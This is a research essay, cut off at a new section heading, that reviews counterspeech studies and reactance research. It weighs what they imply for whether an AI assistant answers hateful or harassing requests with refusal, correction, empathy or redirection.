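# What counterspeech research implies for how AI assistants answer hateful or harassing requests

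## Hateful requests and four ways to answer them

Counterspeech challenges hateful speech with a reply instead of removing it, as when someone disputes a racist comment under a news article. Researchers in political science, psychology and computer science have studied such replies for more than a decade, mostly on social media. A related problem arises when people ask AI assistants to write slurs, to agree that some ethnic group is dishonest, or to sharpen an insult before it goes to a classmate. The assistant can refuse outright, state a fact, appeal to the person's sympathy or offer something else. Counterspeech research can help in choosing among these answers, but it developed around a different situation, in which the hateful words are already public and other people are reading them.

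### Hate speech, harassment and counterspeech

International human rights law does not define hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. It includes cartoons, memes and gestures as well as words, but excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. A rant about a church's members would therefore count, but a satire on the church's teaching about divorce would not. A hateful request is a message that asks an assistant to produce, endorse or improve content attacking people for a group trait.

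Harassment does not have to be about a group trait. *Defining Online Harassment*, a glossary from PEN America, which defends writers and free expression, defines it by whether the targeting is "pervasive or severe". One death threat is severe enough. A single insult usually isn't, but a steady run of them is pervasive. UNRIC's *Cyberbullying*, a United Nations page about a campaign by the children's agency UNICEF, likewise describes cyberbullying as repeated behaviour aimed at scaring, angering or shaming someone. Repetition is hard for an assistant to judge because it sees only one message. The insult that somebody wants help with may be the victim's first or the fortieth that week. A harassing request is a message asking for help to insult, threaten, humiliate or bully a particular person. The requester is whoever sends a hateful or harassing request, and the target is the person or group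 that the content would attack. One message can be both hateful and harassing, as when a pupil wants an ethnic joke about a named classmate.

Definitions of counterspeech vary too. The Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit that studies speech likely to provoke violence between groups, calls it "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it". The Future of Free Speech's *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech* lists this definition with several others, some of which require the reply to be civil. The Project also distinguishes counterspeech from counternarrative, which opposes a view without answering anyone in particular, as a feminist essay opposes misogyny. American lawyers trace the idea behind counterspeech to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced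 silence". *Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* (Wright, Ruths and colleagues, 2017) points out that he offered no data. Little data appeared for most of a century afterward.

Susan Benesch of the Dangerous Speech Project and her co-workers read through exchanges on Twitter and sorted the replies into eight strategies, which later researchers have mostly reused with small changes. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, list them:

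- presenting facts
- pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction
- warning of consequences
- affiliation, meaning a bond with the speaker or with the target
- denouncing the speech as hateful
- humour
- tone, for instance a kind one
- images and other media

*Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a practical guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues from the same project, recommends warnings, labelling, empathy, humour and images. It advises against insults and, more surprisingly, against fact-checking as a way to sway the person who wrote the hateful post. This advice deserves some caution because of how the team gathered its evidence. They looked for "golden conversations", in which someone replied to a hateful post and the person who wrote it then apologised, recanted or deleted something, and they found most of their cases in news reports and other literature. Such cases can show that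 a kind reply sometimes precedes an apology, but not how often.

### Five kinds of message

It is easy to lump together five kinds of message that call for different handling. Here is an invented example of each.

- A request for hateful content: "Write a post saying immigrants are too lazy to hold down a job."
- A request to harass a named person: "Give me a comment for Maya's photo that will make her delete it."
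- A bigoted claim that seeks agreement: "Immigrants commit nearly all the crime in this town. You know it's true, right?"
- Abuse aimed at the assistant: "You are a useless heap of scrap."
- A legitimate request that looks similar: "I moderate a school forum. List some coded insults against Roma pupils so I can catch them."

The claim about crime is still a hateful request because the requester wants the assistant to endorse it. But the assistant can withhold only its agreement, so it must either say something about immigrants and crime or visibly avoid the subject. Abuse aimed at the assistant usually has no human target, so research on protecting targets has little bearing on it.

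The moderator's message is difficult because its wording can exactly match a hateful request. The same is true of messages from a historian who wants a piece of wartime propaganda explained, or a novelist who needs dialogue for a bigoted sheriff. Their purposes differ from a hateful requester's, but the assistant has only the requester's account of the purpose, and anyone can claim to moderate a forum. Any policy that makes hateful content harder to get will therefore obstruct some people who need it for decent reasons, and a comparison of the possible answers should include that harm.

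### Four answers to one request

Suppose a pupil tells an assistant that his classmate Maya has eczema, that it is catching, and that he wants a comment under her photo telling everyone to keep away from her, as nasty as possible. Four short answers are open to the assistant:

- Refusal: "I won't write that comment. It would humiliate her."
- Correction: "Eczema isn't contagious. Nobody can catch it by sitting next to her."
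- Empathy-based reply: "Picture her opening her phone tonight and reading that the whole class should avoid her, over a rash she can't help."
- Redirection: "I won't write this one. If you two have fallen out, I can help you tell her privately what's bothering you."

An assistant can do all four in three sentences. Benesch and her co-workers saw people on Twitter combine several strategies in a single tweet. Combining them is sensible in practice but makes research harder, because researchers can't tell from a good result which part of a mixed answer was responsible.

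Two other replies are easy to mistake for these. "That's bullying, and it's a hateful thing to ask" is a label-only reply, which condemns the request without giving evidence or argument. "It's always good to be clear about personal boundaries at school" is partial compliance, a general answer that doesn't help the pupil or tell him that the assistant is declining.

The eczema example also makes correction look slightly more useful than it is, because the pupil's request rests on a false claim, which a single sentence can fix. A request for a comment that makes Maya feel ugly contains no claim to correct.

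*Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which people and AI systems produced or judged counterspeech together, and sorted the strategies into families. Correction belongs with the "cognitive" strategies and the empathy-based reply with the "affective" ones. A refusal that gives a moral reason resembles the "normative" family, and redirection is close to the "transformative" one, where the replier reformulates harmful content or replaces it with something else. A bare refusal fits none of the families, because commenters on social media can't withhold a stranger's post and researchers had no reason to list withholding as a strategy. Counterspeech studies are therefore least informative about bare refusal, the simplest answer an assistant can give, and evidence about it has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what happens when platforms remove posts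 and ban users.

### How an answer could reduce harm

The most obvious route is withholding the content. If the assistant doesn't write the comment and nobody else does either, Maya never reads it. But the pupil can rephrase his request, try another model or write the comment himself, all of which count as substitution. Benesch and colleagues similarly point out that people whose posts are deleted can always go to another platform. If an assistant turns down 100 such requests and 70 of the requesters get their comment some other way, the refusals have prevented 30 comments at most. The real share has to be measured, but it surely depends on what is requested. A requester can write a one-line insult unaided in seconds, but not two hundred differently worded messages for a harassment campaign or a fluent pamphlet in a language he can't write.

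An answer can also signal a norm, a shared expectation about how people behave or ought to. *Counterspeech* (Buerger, 2024), a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, found that internet users generally take cues from one another, for good and ill. Much of this influence comes from descriptive norms, people's impressions of what others around them actually do. It is not clear that a machine can supply such an impression. The pupil learns something about his class when three classmates tell him to leave Maya alone, but he may learn only what a technology company permits when an assistant says it. Chung and colleagues note that the speaker's identity matters for persuasion and that members of the hateful writer's own group are better placed to change behaviour. An assistant belongs to no one's group. Its answer could still remind someone who has lost his temper of a norm he already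 accepts.

The aim of correction is to change a belief. Where hostility rests on a factual claim, convincing the person that the claim is false may remove some of the hostility, and researchers often treat a change of attitude as a step towards a change of behaviour. The standard objection is that people who are committed to a conclusion tend to fit new facts to it or find other grounds for it, which is known as motivated reasoning. Benesch and colleagues were sceptical of fact-checking for this reason, but they were looking at short public exchanges, often with people defending a position in front of others. An assistant can ask for the person's evidence and respond to it for as long as the person keeps talking. Researchers have run some experiments to test whether this makes a difference.

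Prompting empathy, if it works, does so by getting someone to picture a target they were not thinking about. The guide by Benesch and colleagues describes two approaches for human counterspeakers, which are to speak as a member of the group under attack and tell the author that the remark hurt, or to claim common ground with the author, for example as a fellow conservative. An assistant that said either thing would be lying. It can describe what other people have experienced, but that is probably less effective. Prompting empathy may also backfire when a request is deliberately cruel, since the pupil who wants Maya to suffer may read a description of her suffering as confirmation that the comment would hurt her.

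Finally, an assistant can redirect the requester to another way of getting what they want. Abusive text is often only a means to some other aim, such as settling a quarrel, amusing friends or letting off steam after a bad day. Redirection serves that aim without the abuse. It also gives the person something they can use, which may make them less tempted to get the original text elsewhere. But the alternative can still be harmful. A politely worded message that tells Maya not to sit with the group any more still excludes her.

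### How an answer could make things worse

The main risk is reactance, in which people who feel pressured or lectured resist and sometimes double down. The psychologist Jack Brehm first proposed the theory in 1966, according to *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015). *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) explains that people value their freedom to act and think as they choose, so a message that threatens or removes some of it provokes an unpleasant mix of anger and hostile thoughts. To relieve this feeling, they may do the forbidden thing, like it more than before, argue back, or decide that the source is contemptible. For example, a man told not to say hateful things about immigrants might repeat them more loudly.

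Readers tend to hear "you must" and "you have to" as controlling, and "you could" and "consider" as leaving the choice to them, according to *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ-donation campaigns. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found a correlation of 0.20 between controlling language and reactance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It also found that anger was associated with less persuasion (−0.23). *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second meta-analysis, covered 10,658 people in studies of health messages. Its results broadly agreed with reactance theory but differed a good deal from study to study.

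Much less of this work involves chatbots. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people imagine everyday choices, such as ordering a large pizza or watering the garden with a hose, and then read a chatbot's comment. "You should not" wording raised reactance and weakened people's intention to follow the advice. Wording like "I respect your choice, but have you considered" did better on both counts, but people found it dull. These findings are hard to apply to the request about Maya's photo. No assistant should tell the pupil that it respects his choice to humiliate her. The chatbot in the experiment also only gave advice, which people could ignore, whereas a refusal takes an option away, and courteous phrasing can soften that but not undo it.

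The evidence conflicts on whether it helps that the reply comes from a machine. *When artificial social agents try to persuade people* (2011) reports an experiment in which advice provoked less reactance as text alone than with a still picture or a film clip alongside, which suggests that people resist advice less when the adviser seems less like a person. Cox and colleagues cite a study of dietary advice that found the reverse, with people reacting worse to commanding language in text than from a robot that used non-verbal cues.

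Besides reactance, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* names reluctance to change and concern about deception as reasons people resist. A requester who thinks the company behind an assistant has a political slant may calmly dismiss a correction, and gentler wording would not change that.

### From a public post to a private request

Most of the evidence is about public posts, but requests to an assistant differ from them in ways that change which mechanisms can work.

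A conversation with an assistant is one-to-one and usually private. Wright and colleagues, who sort counterspeech by how many people are on each side, think private exchanges have an advantage because people may be less guarded and more open to disagreement. Their best-known case is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the fiercely anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church, joined Twitter to spread its message and left the church after long conversations with strangers she met there, some of them over private messaging apps. Her case is an unsafe guide to what an assistant can do. She has said that she came to care what those people thought of her, and they talked about music and food as well as doctrine, whereas the pupil with the nasty comment wants thirty seconds of the assistant's time.

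Privacy also removes the audience, which is the larger loss. Buerger reports from interviews that most counterspeakers are mainly trying to reach bystanders, people who witness hate or bullying but are neither its author nor its target, rather than to convert the author. A reply succeeds with bystanders if it discourages them from joining in or moves them to speak up too. An assistant's private answer can do neither, and it can't comfort the target, who doesn't know that the conversation took place. Any benefit that studies find among bystanders therefore depends on an audience that a private request lacks. An assistant can still signal norms, but only in a weaker form, to the requester alone. Withholding, changing a belief, prompting empathy and offering another route need no audience. Some private exchanges do reach an audience, for example when four teenagers share one phone or a requester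 posts a screenshot of the refusal to mock it.

A reply to a hateful post comes after publication, so the best it can get from the author is an apology or a deletion. An assistant has the advantage of receiving the request before the content exists, when it can still prevent it. However, its success is harder to observe. Anyone can see that a tweet has been deleted, but someone watching the conversation can't tell whether the pupil dropped the comment or wrote it himself ten minutes later.

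The requester also wants something written. Someone who has already posted an insult needs nothing from the people who reply, but the requester needs the assistant's help. That gives the assistant some leverage, and it gives the requester a reason to push, rephrase or invent a harmless purpose. The assistant has to reply, unlike a user who can scroll past a hateful comment.

The reply also comes from a machine, which has no standing in the requester's circle, no feelings to hurt and no friendship to withdraw. But it can answer at any hour and at any length, and it faces none of the risks of human counterspeakers, who sometimes become targets themselves.

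### Reading the experiments

Bélanger and colleagues used methods common to similar studies to test whether messages against the extremist group Islamic State reduce sympathy for it. They recruited 886 American Muslims and randomly assigned each person to read one of ten texts. Nine were versions of the message, one for each combination of three sources and three themes. The tenth was a neutral passage about political systems, and the people who read it formed the control group, which shows how people answer without seeing the message.

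Leaving the choice to chance is called randomised assignment. It ensures that any earlier differences between the groups, whether in age, devoutness, prior sympathies or traits nobody measured, are due to chance. Without it, comparisons can mislead. Suppose an assistant's logs showed that requesters behaved better after an empathy-based reply than after a refusal. The reply might have worked, or the assistant might have been giving empathy-based replies to the milder cases.

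Researchers usually report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the calculation is

effect = (average with the message − average in the control group) ÷ SD.

In the Islamic State study, people rated their support on a scale from 1 to 7, and the SD was 1.55, so an effect of 0.1 SD would be a small shift of about 0.16 points. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the message would have the better score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation of 0.20 between controlling language and reactance converts to roughly 0.4 SD for two groups of equal size. At that size, the person who saw controlling language would show more reactance about 61 times in 100. This effect is noticeable, but it is on how annoyed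 people feel, not on what they do later.

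## Replies to hateful posts: field experiments and conversation records

The most direct way to test whether counterspeech works is to reply to people who have just posted something hateful and watch what they do next. Researchers ran at least six such experiments on Twitter (now X) between 2015 and 2024, using nearly the same method each time. They searched for users who posted slurs or attacked particular groups, then randomly assigned each one to receive a reply or to join a control group that received none. The replies came from researchers' accounts made to look like those of ordinary users. Over the following weeks, the researchers counted each person's hateful posts. In the later experiments, they also checked whether the user had deleted the post they replied to.

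Two groups of people will always differ a little by chance, so researchers report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as theirs if the reply had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. About one in twenty tests of an ineffective reply will still be significant, so a team that measures many outcomes should correct its p-values upward, and some of these teams did. The correction matters because several of the best-known findings on counterspeech have p-values very close to 0.05.

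### Who does the rebuking

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, kept the reply's wording the same and varied the apparent sender. His 242 subjects were, as far as he could tell, white men who had tweeted a slur for Black people at another user in August or September 2015 and who used offensive words in at least 3% of their tweets. The reply reminded them that this kind of harassment hurts real people. It came from an account with a cartoon portrait of a white or Black man and a matching name. Some accounts had at most ten followers, while others had at least 500, which Munger had bought.

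Only the white account with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. The men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week, and 0.11 fewer over the first month. After two months, Munger could no longer detect a difference. The same message produced no significant reduction when it came from a white account with few followers, or from a black account with few or many followers.

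The rebuke seems to have backfired in one subgroup. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those rebuked by the black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week than the control group did. Munger had expected these men to be more responsive. But each condition had only about 17 of them, so the rise is better treated as a lead to follow up than as a finding. His main result also calls for caution because the groups were small. With 50 men in each, only a large measured difference can reach significance, so if the true effect is small, a significant result will overstate it.

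Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, also found that the source of a message mattered. They replied to 957 users, mostly in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. Of the five versions of the reply, two appealed to a shared Arab identity or a shared religion, two made the same appeals with an endorsement from elite figures, and one mentioned no identity. Only the endorsed appeal to shared religion reduced anti-Shia tweets, by 0.9 relative to the control group on the first day and 1.6 over the rest of the first week, and the effect was still significant at the end of the month. In Yemen, Syria and Iraq, where sectarian violence was part of daily life, no version had a significant effect in the first two weeks, but the study included fewer than 200 users there.

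The fall on the first day is suspiciously large, and some of it might have happened without any reply. Users had posted an average of 0.78 anti-Shia tweets on the comparison day before the replies. An average can't fall below zero, so a group whose average dropped by more than 0.9 must have started well above everyone else's, and groups that start high tend to drift back down on their own.

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, relied on the threat of punishment rather than group identity. In the summer of 2020 they tracked several thousand new accounts that had used hateful words and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. From the followers of 27 suspended accounts, they then picked 4,327 who regularly used hateful terms themselves. Most of these followers got a public tweet saying that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, apparently for hateful language,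 and that they could be next. The tweet came from an account with about 100 followers.

In the week after the warning, the hateful share of the warned users' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a reduction of a tenth. The researchers found no effect after a month. They tested six versions of the warning and could not reliably tell their effects apart, but the two that stressed the consequences of losing an account did worst, which is odd if people were responding out of fear. The researchers suggest instead that a warning makes people notice how they have been talking. They found no sign of a backlash in any of their estimates, though they caution that an official warning from Twitter might provoke one.

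An account with no status had an effect here, but not in Munger's experiment. One difference is that the followers could check the warning, because someone they had chosen to follow had disappeared from the site.

### Empathy against warnings

Empathy is well regarded in this field largely because of a study by Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*. In the winter of 2020–21, they replied to English-speaking users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. The replies used empathy, a warning or humour, and were modelled on ones that campaign groups already send. A typical empathy reply was "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The warnings were along the lines of "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too". The humorous reply was a picture of an animal with a caption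 such as "Please stop tweeting". Of the 1,350 users in the analysis, 259 were in the empathy group and 538 in the control group.

Empathetic replies raised the chance that a user deleted the tweet by 8.4 percentage points, or 0.21 SD (p = 0.009, or 0.053 after correction). Taken at face value, that is about one extra deletion for every twelve replies. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect on any outcome.

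The other result people quote from this experiment, that empathy cut later hate by 0.1 SD, is much less certain. It amounts to 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over four weeks. Its p-value is 0.056, or 0.112 after correction, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The same users also posted about 92 fewer tweets in total, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly. The reply may have made them less hateful, or it may just have made them tweet less for a while.

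A year later several of the same researchers returned with a larger sample and asked which kind of empathy works best. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, studied 2,102 users, most of them probably in the United States, and wrote four kinds of reply:

- Imagining: consider how hurtful this tweet would be if you belonged to the group it attacks.
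- Analogy: think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter, because that is how members of this group must feel.
- Testimony: a friend or colleague of mine from this group has received tweets like this, and they hurt every time.
- Disapproval: I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this.

In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who received a disapproving reply and 8.7% of those who received one of the three replies that asked for a change of perspective. The 3.6 percentage point increase for the perspective replies is the most robust positive result in this group of experiments (p = 0.003, or 0.012 after correction), but it is small, equal to one extra deletion for about every 28 replies. The testimony reply, which is closest to the empathy message of the earlier experiment, raised deletion by 0.12 SD, compared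 with 0.21 SD for that message. This increase was barely significant before correction and not significant afterward.

Gennaro and colleagues showed that asking for a change of perspective works better than not replying, but they did not show that it works better than disapproval. None of the perspective replies differed significantly from disapproval, and even analogy, which did best, had a p-value of 0.10 in that comparison. The difference between disapproval and silence was not significant either. An assistant has to give some reply, so the unsettled comparison between perspective replies and disapproval matters most for it.

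The researchers found no significant fall in later hate. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's posts and 0.3% of the treated users' posts. Tweets that received a perspective reply got fewer likes from other users (0.9 on average, against 2.0 in the control group), which suggests some effect on bystanders. But the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so the extra deletions account for part of this drop, and the result is no longer significant after correction.

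Two of the researchers also read the 418 answers from the people they had rebuked. Of these, 180 doubled down or attacked the account, 225 were neutral, and 13 (about 3%) contained an apology of the kind that Benesch and her co-workers collected as "golden conversations". No kind of reply drew noticeably more attacks than another.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, got almost the opposite result. In June and July 2024 they studied 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X. Some received one of five prewritten empathy messages, and others one of five prewritten warnings that hateful posts can damage a person's job prospects, relationships or legal position. For two further groups, Meta's openly available Llama 3 70B wrote an empathy message or a warning of 30 to 40 words tailored to each post. The researchers checked the tone of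 each reply and then followed the users for two weeks.

In the control group, 7.1% of users deleted their post, compared with 3.9% of those who received a prewritten empathetic reply and 3.7% of those who received an AI-written one. After adjusting for differences among users, the researchers found that deletion fell by 2.6 percentage points with prewritten empathy (p = 0.055) and 2.9 points with AI-written empathy (p = 0.0345). Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, although the researchers' discussion treats both as significant. The prewritten warning did not change deletion, but users who received it later wrote an average of 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group (p = 0.022), which averaged about nine.

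The "backfire" in the paper's title rests mostly on comparisons between AI-written and prewritten replies. Users who got an AI-written warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than users who got a prewritten warning (p = 0.032). The language of users who got AI-written empathy became more toxic than that of users who got prewritten empathy, by 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.048). AI-written replies did not do significantly worse than no reply on either outcome. Tailoring the replies therefore brought no benefit and made results worse on two measures, but AI-written empathy was demonstrably worse than no reply only on deletion.

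| Experiment | Reply, compared with none | Deletion of the post | Later hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Empathy | up 8.4 points (p = 0.009) | 1.3 fewer in four weeks (p = 0.056) |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Warning | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Three perspective replies, pooled | up 3.6 points (p = 0.003) | no significant change in share (p = 0.178) |
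| Bär and colleagues | Prewritten empathy | down 2.6 points (p = 0.055) | no significant change |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written empathy | down 2.9 points (p = 0.0345) | no significant change |
| Bär and colleagues | Prewritten warning | no significant change | 1.03 fewer in two weeks (p = 0.022) |
| Bär and colleagues | AI-written warning | no significant change | no significant change |

These p-values are not corrected for multiple testing. Bär and colleagues ran eighteen tests, comparing four kinds of reply with silence on three outcomes and then the AI-written replies with the prewritten ones on the same outcomes. With the correction Hangartner and colleagues used, the p-value for prewritten warnings rises from 0.022 to about 0.07. The case for warnings is therefore no stronger than the case for empathy, and arguably weaker, since Gennaro and colleagues' deletion result remains significant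 after correction.

### Why the experiments disagree

Bär and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the platform changed. By several accounts, Twitter (now X) became more hostile after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, with fewer repercussions for abusive users. One result from their study supports this explanation. People who paid for X Premium, whose posts X promotes and is less likely to remove, reacted to empathy with more toxic language than other users did.

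The rest of their data fit the explanation badly. If people on X no longer feared repercussions, warnings about repercussions should have been the first replies to stop working, but a prewritten warning was the only reply that reduced hateful posts. People were also still deleting posts, and the control group's deletion rate was higher in 2024 than in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, even though the 2024 follow-up was half as long.

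Messages could still change behaviour on X after its sale, at least in Nigeria. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, ran an advertising campaign there from November 2023 to April 2024 with 73,136 users who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. About half were eligible to see a 42-second video in which Nigerian actors, musicians and a comedian asked people to stop posting hate about other ethnic groups. Hate posts in this group fell by 2.5% compared with the control group (p = 0.032), and about three quarters of the fall persisted over the next four months.

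This is only loosely comparable with a reply to a particular post, because the users saw an advertisement featuring famous people and nobody rebuked them personally. Their total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so the drop in hateful posts may simply reflect less posting overall, as in the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues. The campaign had no significant effect on users with an above-average share of hateful posts, who most resemble the people in the reply experiments. A change in the platform can't be the whole explanation, though it may well be part of it.

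The "empathy" messages changed more between 2021 and 2024 than the shared label suggests. The 2021 example was a single sentence that named the group. The prewritten empathy messages of 2024 were around forty words long, named no group, and read rather like slogans. One ended "Together, we can build a kinder world. Let's lead by example." Three of the five included the words "we must", the sort of controlling language associated with reactance. The AI-written messages often did name the group, but they were also preachy. One reply to a user who had complained about Muslims said it was "unfair to generalize an entire community".

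Wording could also explain why prewritten warnings did better than AI-written ones. The prewritten warnings were mostly about the user's own future, while the AI-written ones tended to condemn the post first and end with the warning. Some of the AI-written warnings were also hard to believe. For example, a user who had called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite was warned that such language could have "potential legal repercussions". Yildirim and colleagues had designed their experiment around warnings that users would have reason to believe.

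The two studies also differ in the posts they included. Gennaro and colleagues accepted a tweet only if it attacked people for something like their religion or ethnicity. Bär and colleagues searched for posts using a list of words that included "nazi" and "parasite". One of their printed examples calls Joe Biden a Nazi, which the United Nations definition of hate speech would not cover. An appeal to empathy with a minority seems unlikely to affect whoever wrote that post. It is unclear how common such posts were in the sample, but if there were many, the study would understate the effect of empathy.

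Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, is another possible explanation. Bär and colleagues dismiss it because their sample was larger than those in the earlier experiments they cite. They are right about deletion, but their p-value is better evidence for this than their sample size. Calculating from that p-value, the effects of prewritten empathy compatible with their data range from a fall of about 5 points to roughly no change. The rise of 3.6 points that Gennaro and colleagues found is well outside this range. A larger sample would have narrowed the range but probably would not have turned a fall into a rise.

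A better criticism of the early successes is that the experiments had low statistical power. The gain in deletion shrank from 8.4 points to 3.6 when much the same team repeated the experiment with more people, as usually happens when a small experiment gets a lucky result. Low power is also a problem for every finding about later hate, because a few prolific users can swing a group's average. Most of these experiments could not have distinguished a modest but worthwhile reduction from no reduction.

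Finally, people may have recognised that a machine wrote the AI replies. Bär and colleagues suggest that users who noticed might have felt deceived, or resented sympathy from software. This suspicion is reasonable. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, cite research in which both people and software could tell AI-written counterspeech from human-written counterspeech, partly by its politeness. (In their own study, readers rated some tailored replies as more persuasive than generic ones and others as worse.) But this can't explain why empathy failed in 2024, because the messages people had written in advance did about as badly on deletion as the AI-written ones. It could explain why AI-written warnings did worse than prewritten ones. Testing this would require sending everybody the same text and varying only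 whether readers believed a machine had written it.

Wording and the choice of posts seem the most promising explanations, if only because the others don't fit the data well. A simple experiment could settle the matter by sending the short replies of 2021 and the long ones of 2024 to the same kinds of users in the same month.

### Corrections and plain disagreement

None of these experiments tested a correction. The closest is *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, a 2021 experiment by Mosleh and colleagues on false political news rather than hate. The researchers publicly replied with a fact-check link to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared a false story. Over the next day, these users retweeted news from less reliable and more partisan sources, and the language of their retweets became more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

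The researchers suggested that being corrected in public distracts people from whether things are true. If so, the damage comes more from the public embarrassment than from being told the facts, and a private correction might avoid it. The experiment can't confirm this, because every correction in it was public. It also measured what people shared afterwards, not whether they still believed the story.

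The other way to study counterspeech is to analyse existing conversations without intervening. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, a period that began with the arrival of large numbers of refugees. Each discussion started from a tweet by a news organisation, journalist, blogger or politician. During this period, an organised group called Reconquista Germanica supported the anti-immigration party AfD, and a second group, Reconquista Internet, formed in 2018 to oppose the first.

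The researchers trained software on human judgements and used it to sort more than a million tweets. One category was plain opinion, which contains no insults but need not be objective or backed by evidence. Their example is a remark that most people don't care what policies are pursued. Another was constructive comment, which covered giving information, asking honest questions and pointing out contradictions. The remaining categories included sarcasm and insults. For each kind of tweet, the researchers then looked at the next tweet by the person it replied to, how the whole discussion developed, and the general tone of the following days.

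Replies that simply stated an opinion, without insults, were followed by the least hate on all three scales. Sarcasm also sometimes accompanied better discussions, especially when the organised groups were present. The finding about opinion is encouraging for people who want to answer a bigoted remark but have no statistics to hand. It also fits poorly with guides that tell counterspeakers to choose a clever strategy, since simply stating an opinion is hardly a strategy.

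Nobody assigned these replies at random, so Lasser and colleagues paired similar cases, a technique called matching. How far we should believe the finding depends on it. For example, two users with similar histories might post similarly angry tweets about refugees in similar discussions, but only one gets a plain opinion in reply. If that user's next tweet is less hateful, and the pattern holds across many thousands of pairs, the reply is a plausible cause. The researchers also allowed for mistakes by their sorting software.

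But matching can only equalise what the researchers measured, and people decide whom to answer and how using clues that aren't in the dataset. They may offer a calm opinion to someone who seems open to one and insult someone who clearly wants a fight. The calm replies would then precede less hate even if they had no influence. Two users may also know each other, or one of them may already be losing interest in the argument. The inference is weaker still for whole discussions and whole days, where the researchers could only test whether more plain opinion at one moment tends to precede less hate at the next. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. For example, the discussions improved briefly after Reconquista Internet appeared, but there were also mass street protests in Germany at about the same time.

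### What carries over to a private request

In a private conversation, the nearest equivalent to deleting a tweet is dropping the idea. Gennaro and colleagues point out that someone may delete a tweet because the reply persuaded them, or because public disapproval and few likes made the tweet less rewarding. An assistant can only persuade, so the deletion figures probably overstate how many requesters would reconsider, although backing down is also less embarrassing without an audience.

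Later hateful posts are the more useful outcome to measure, since an assistant's developers would also want to know what a requester does afterwards. The experiments give little evidence of lasting change. The effect of the suspension warnings disappeared within a month, and the effect of Munger's rebuke within two. No experiment found a significant fall in hateful posts after an empathy reply from an account without standing. A single remark from an assistant is therefore unlikely to change what someone posts next week.

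Munger's experiment is the most discouraging one for an assistant, which can rely only on its words. His decent appeal to empathy had no detectable effect unless it came from the right person. Siegel and Badaan likewise found that an appeal to shared religion needed an endorsement to work. But an assistant has no race or social rank, so it is unlikely to provoke the reaction that Munger saw, if that reaction was real, when a black man with few followers rebuked men who had shown their name or face.

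The experiment with Llama 3 is the closest match in another respect, since an assistant's reply is always machine-written and fitted to the request. It is a reason not to assume that tailoring helps. But Llama 3 is more than two years old and far weaker than the assistants people use now, and it was limited to one short message to a stranger who hadn't asked for it. The requester knows that they are talking to a machine, so they needn't feel tricked, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they would welcome its sympathy for Maya.

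Warnings need the most care. "Your employer may see this" is false of a private chat, but becomes true if the requester is about to publish the result. An assistant could therefore fairly tell the pupil that a comment under Maya's photo will be visible to teachers and parents. It could also mention that the company suspends accounts for repeated requests of this kind, if this is true. To the extent that the suspension warnings worked, they worked on people who could see that the threat was real.

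The risk of a lasting backlash seems modest. Nearly half of the answers that Gennaro and colleagues received were hostile, but those came from people who chose to answer in public, and hostile answers were not associated with a measurable rise in hate later on. The main evidence against this is the drop in deletions after empathy in 2024. A developer can therefore add an appeal to empathy to a refusal with little apparent risk. The messages that performed better were short, and they described a particular group's hurt or reminded readers of their own. An assistant has no friends, so it can't honestly give the testimony about a hurt friend. The analogy to the reader's own experience did slightly better and is honest from any speaker: "Think of the last time someone posted something nasty about you. That's how Maya would feel reading this."

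## Removal, bans and prompts to reword: evidence from platforms

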